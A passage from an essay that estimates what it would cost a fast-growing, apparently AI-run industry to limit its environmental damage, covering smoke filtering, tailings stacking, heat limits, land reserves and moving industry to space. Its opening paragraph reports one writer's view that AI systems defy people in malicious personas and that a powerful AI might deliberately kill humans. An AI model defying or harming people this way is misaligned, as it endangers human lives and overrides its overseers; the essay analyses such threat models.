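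Levin also doubts that a dangerous AI would measure its losses in galaxies. He writes that today's systems usually defy people while in a delusional or malicious persona, and that a more powerful one might kill for similar reasons even if it lost a great deal by doing so. If he is right, the small sacrifice needed to spare people protects them less than Greenblatt thinks. If deaths were mostly deliberate, machines' tolerance for bad air and heat would matter less for human survival, but it would still matter for forests and fish.

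### What partial protection would cost

An industry could also protect some things and not others. If a measure takes up a share s of the resources available for growth, an industry that would have reached a given size in T years gets there about s × T years late. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, growing a thousandfold takes 12 years, so a measure that costs 1% causes a delay of about six weeks. Rough figures for five measures are:

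| Measure | Cost | Delay over thousandfold growth | Main harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sulfur from smoke | 1–2% of a coal plant's electricity | At most 6–12 weeks | Carbon dioxide, heat, mining waste |
| Drying and stacking tailings | Under 0.1% of economic output | A few days | Acid, if air and water get in |
| Limiting heat to 100 times present energy use | Nothing at first, then all further growth on the Earth | No end, unless growth moves to space | Mining waste, toxic chemicals |
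| Reserving half the land | Half the solar power available on land | About 1.2 years, once panels fill the other half | Heat, carbon dioxide, mercury |
| Moving heavy industry into space | Unknown | Under 3 years, by Greenblatt's guess | Waste already on the Earth |

Filters are the easiest to justify, because they also protect servers from corrosion. An industry that ran on solar or nuclear power would have much less smoke to clean, so the actual delay would be shorter. Burners that destroy carbon tetrafluoride would also be worth running, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

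Mines can keep tailings from flowing by squeezing out most of the water and stacking what is left, which costs roughly $5 more per tonne than pumping the tailings into a pond. For the world's 13 billion tonnes a year, that comes to about $65 billion annually. The stacks would still need covers to keep out air and water, and people or machines would have to maintain them for centuries after the mine closed.

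A limit on heat would not restrict the industry until the industry reached it, but by then the Earth would already be 2–3 °C warmer. Blocking some sunlight could raise the limit, though plants would then get less light.

Reserves would protect life well from wastes that stay near their source, such as tailings and acid water, as long as no mine lay upstream. They would not protect it from heat, because a protected forest would warm along with the rest of the planet.

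Moving heavy industry into space is the only one of these measures that would let it keep growing without heating the Earth. Machines would not rust there, but without the wind and rivers that cool power plants on the Earth, they would have to radiate all their heat away. Getting started might not take much energy. Even if rockets wasted 98% of their energy, launching a million tonnes of equipment away from the Earth would take only about half a per cent of what the world uses in a year. But nobody has built a self-sustaining factory even on the Earth, and no one knows how much equipment such a factory would need on the Moon.

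Greenblatt's limit of three years could therefore be much too low. If the move took 30 years, an industry that did not discount the future would still lose only about five billionths of the galaxies it could reach, but one that discounted it at 3% a year would lose more than half of what it hoped to gain. The industry would also have to start early, because at a doubling time of 1.2 years it would grow from ten times today's size to the heat limit of a hundred times in only four years.
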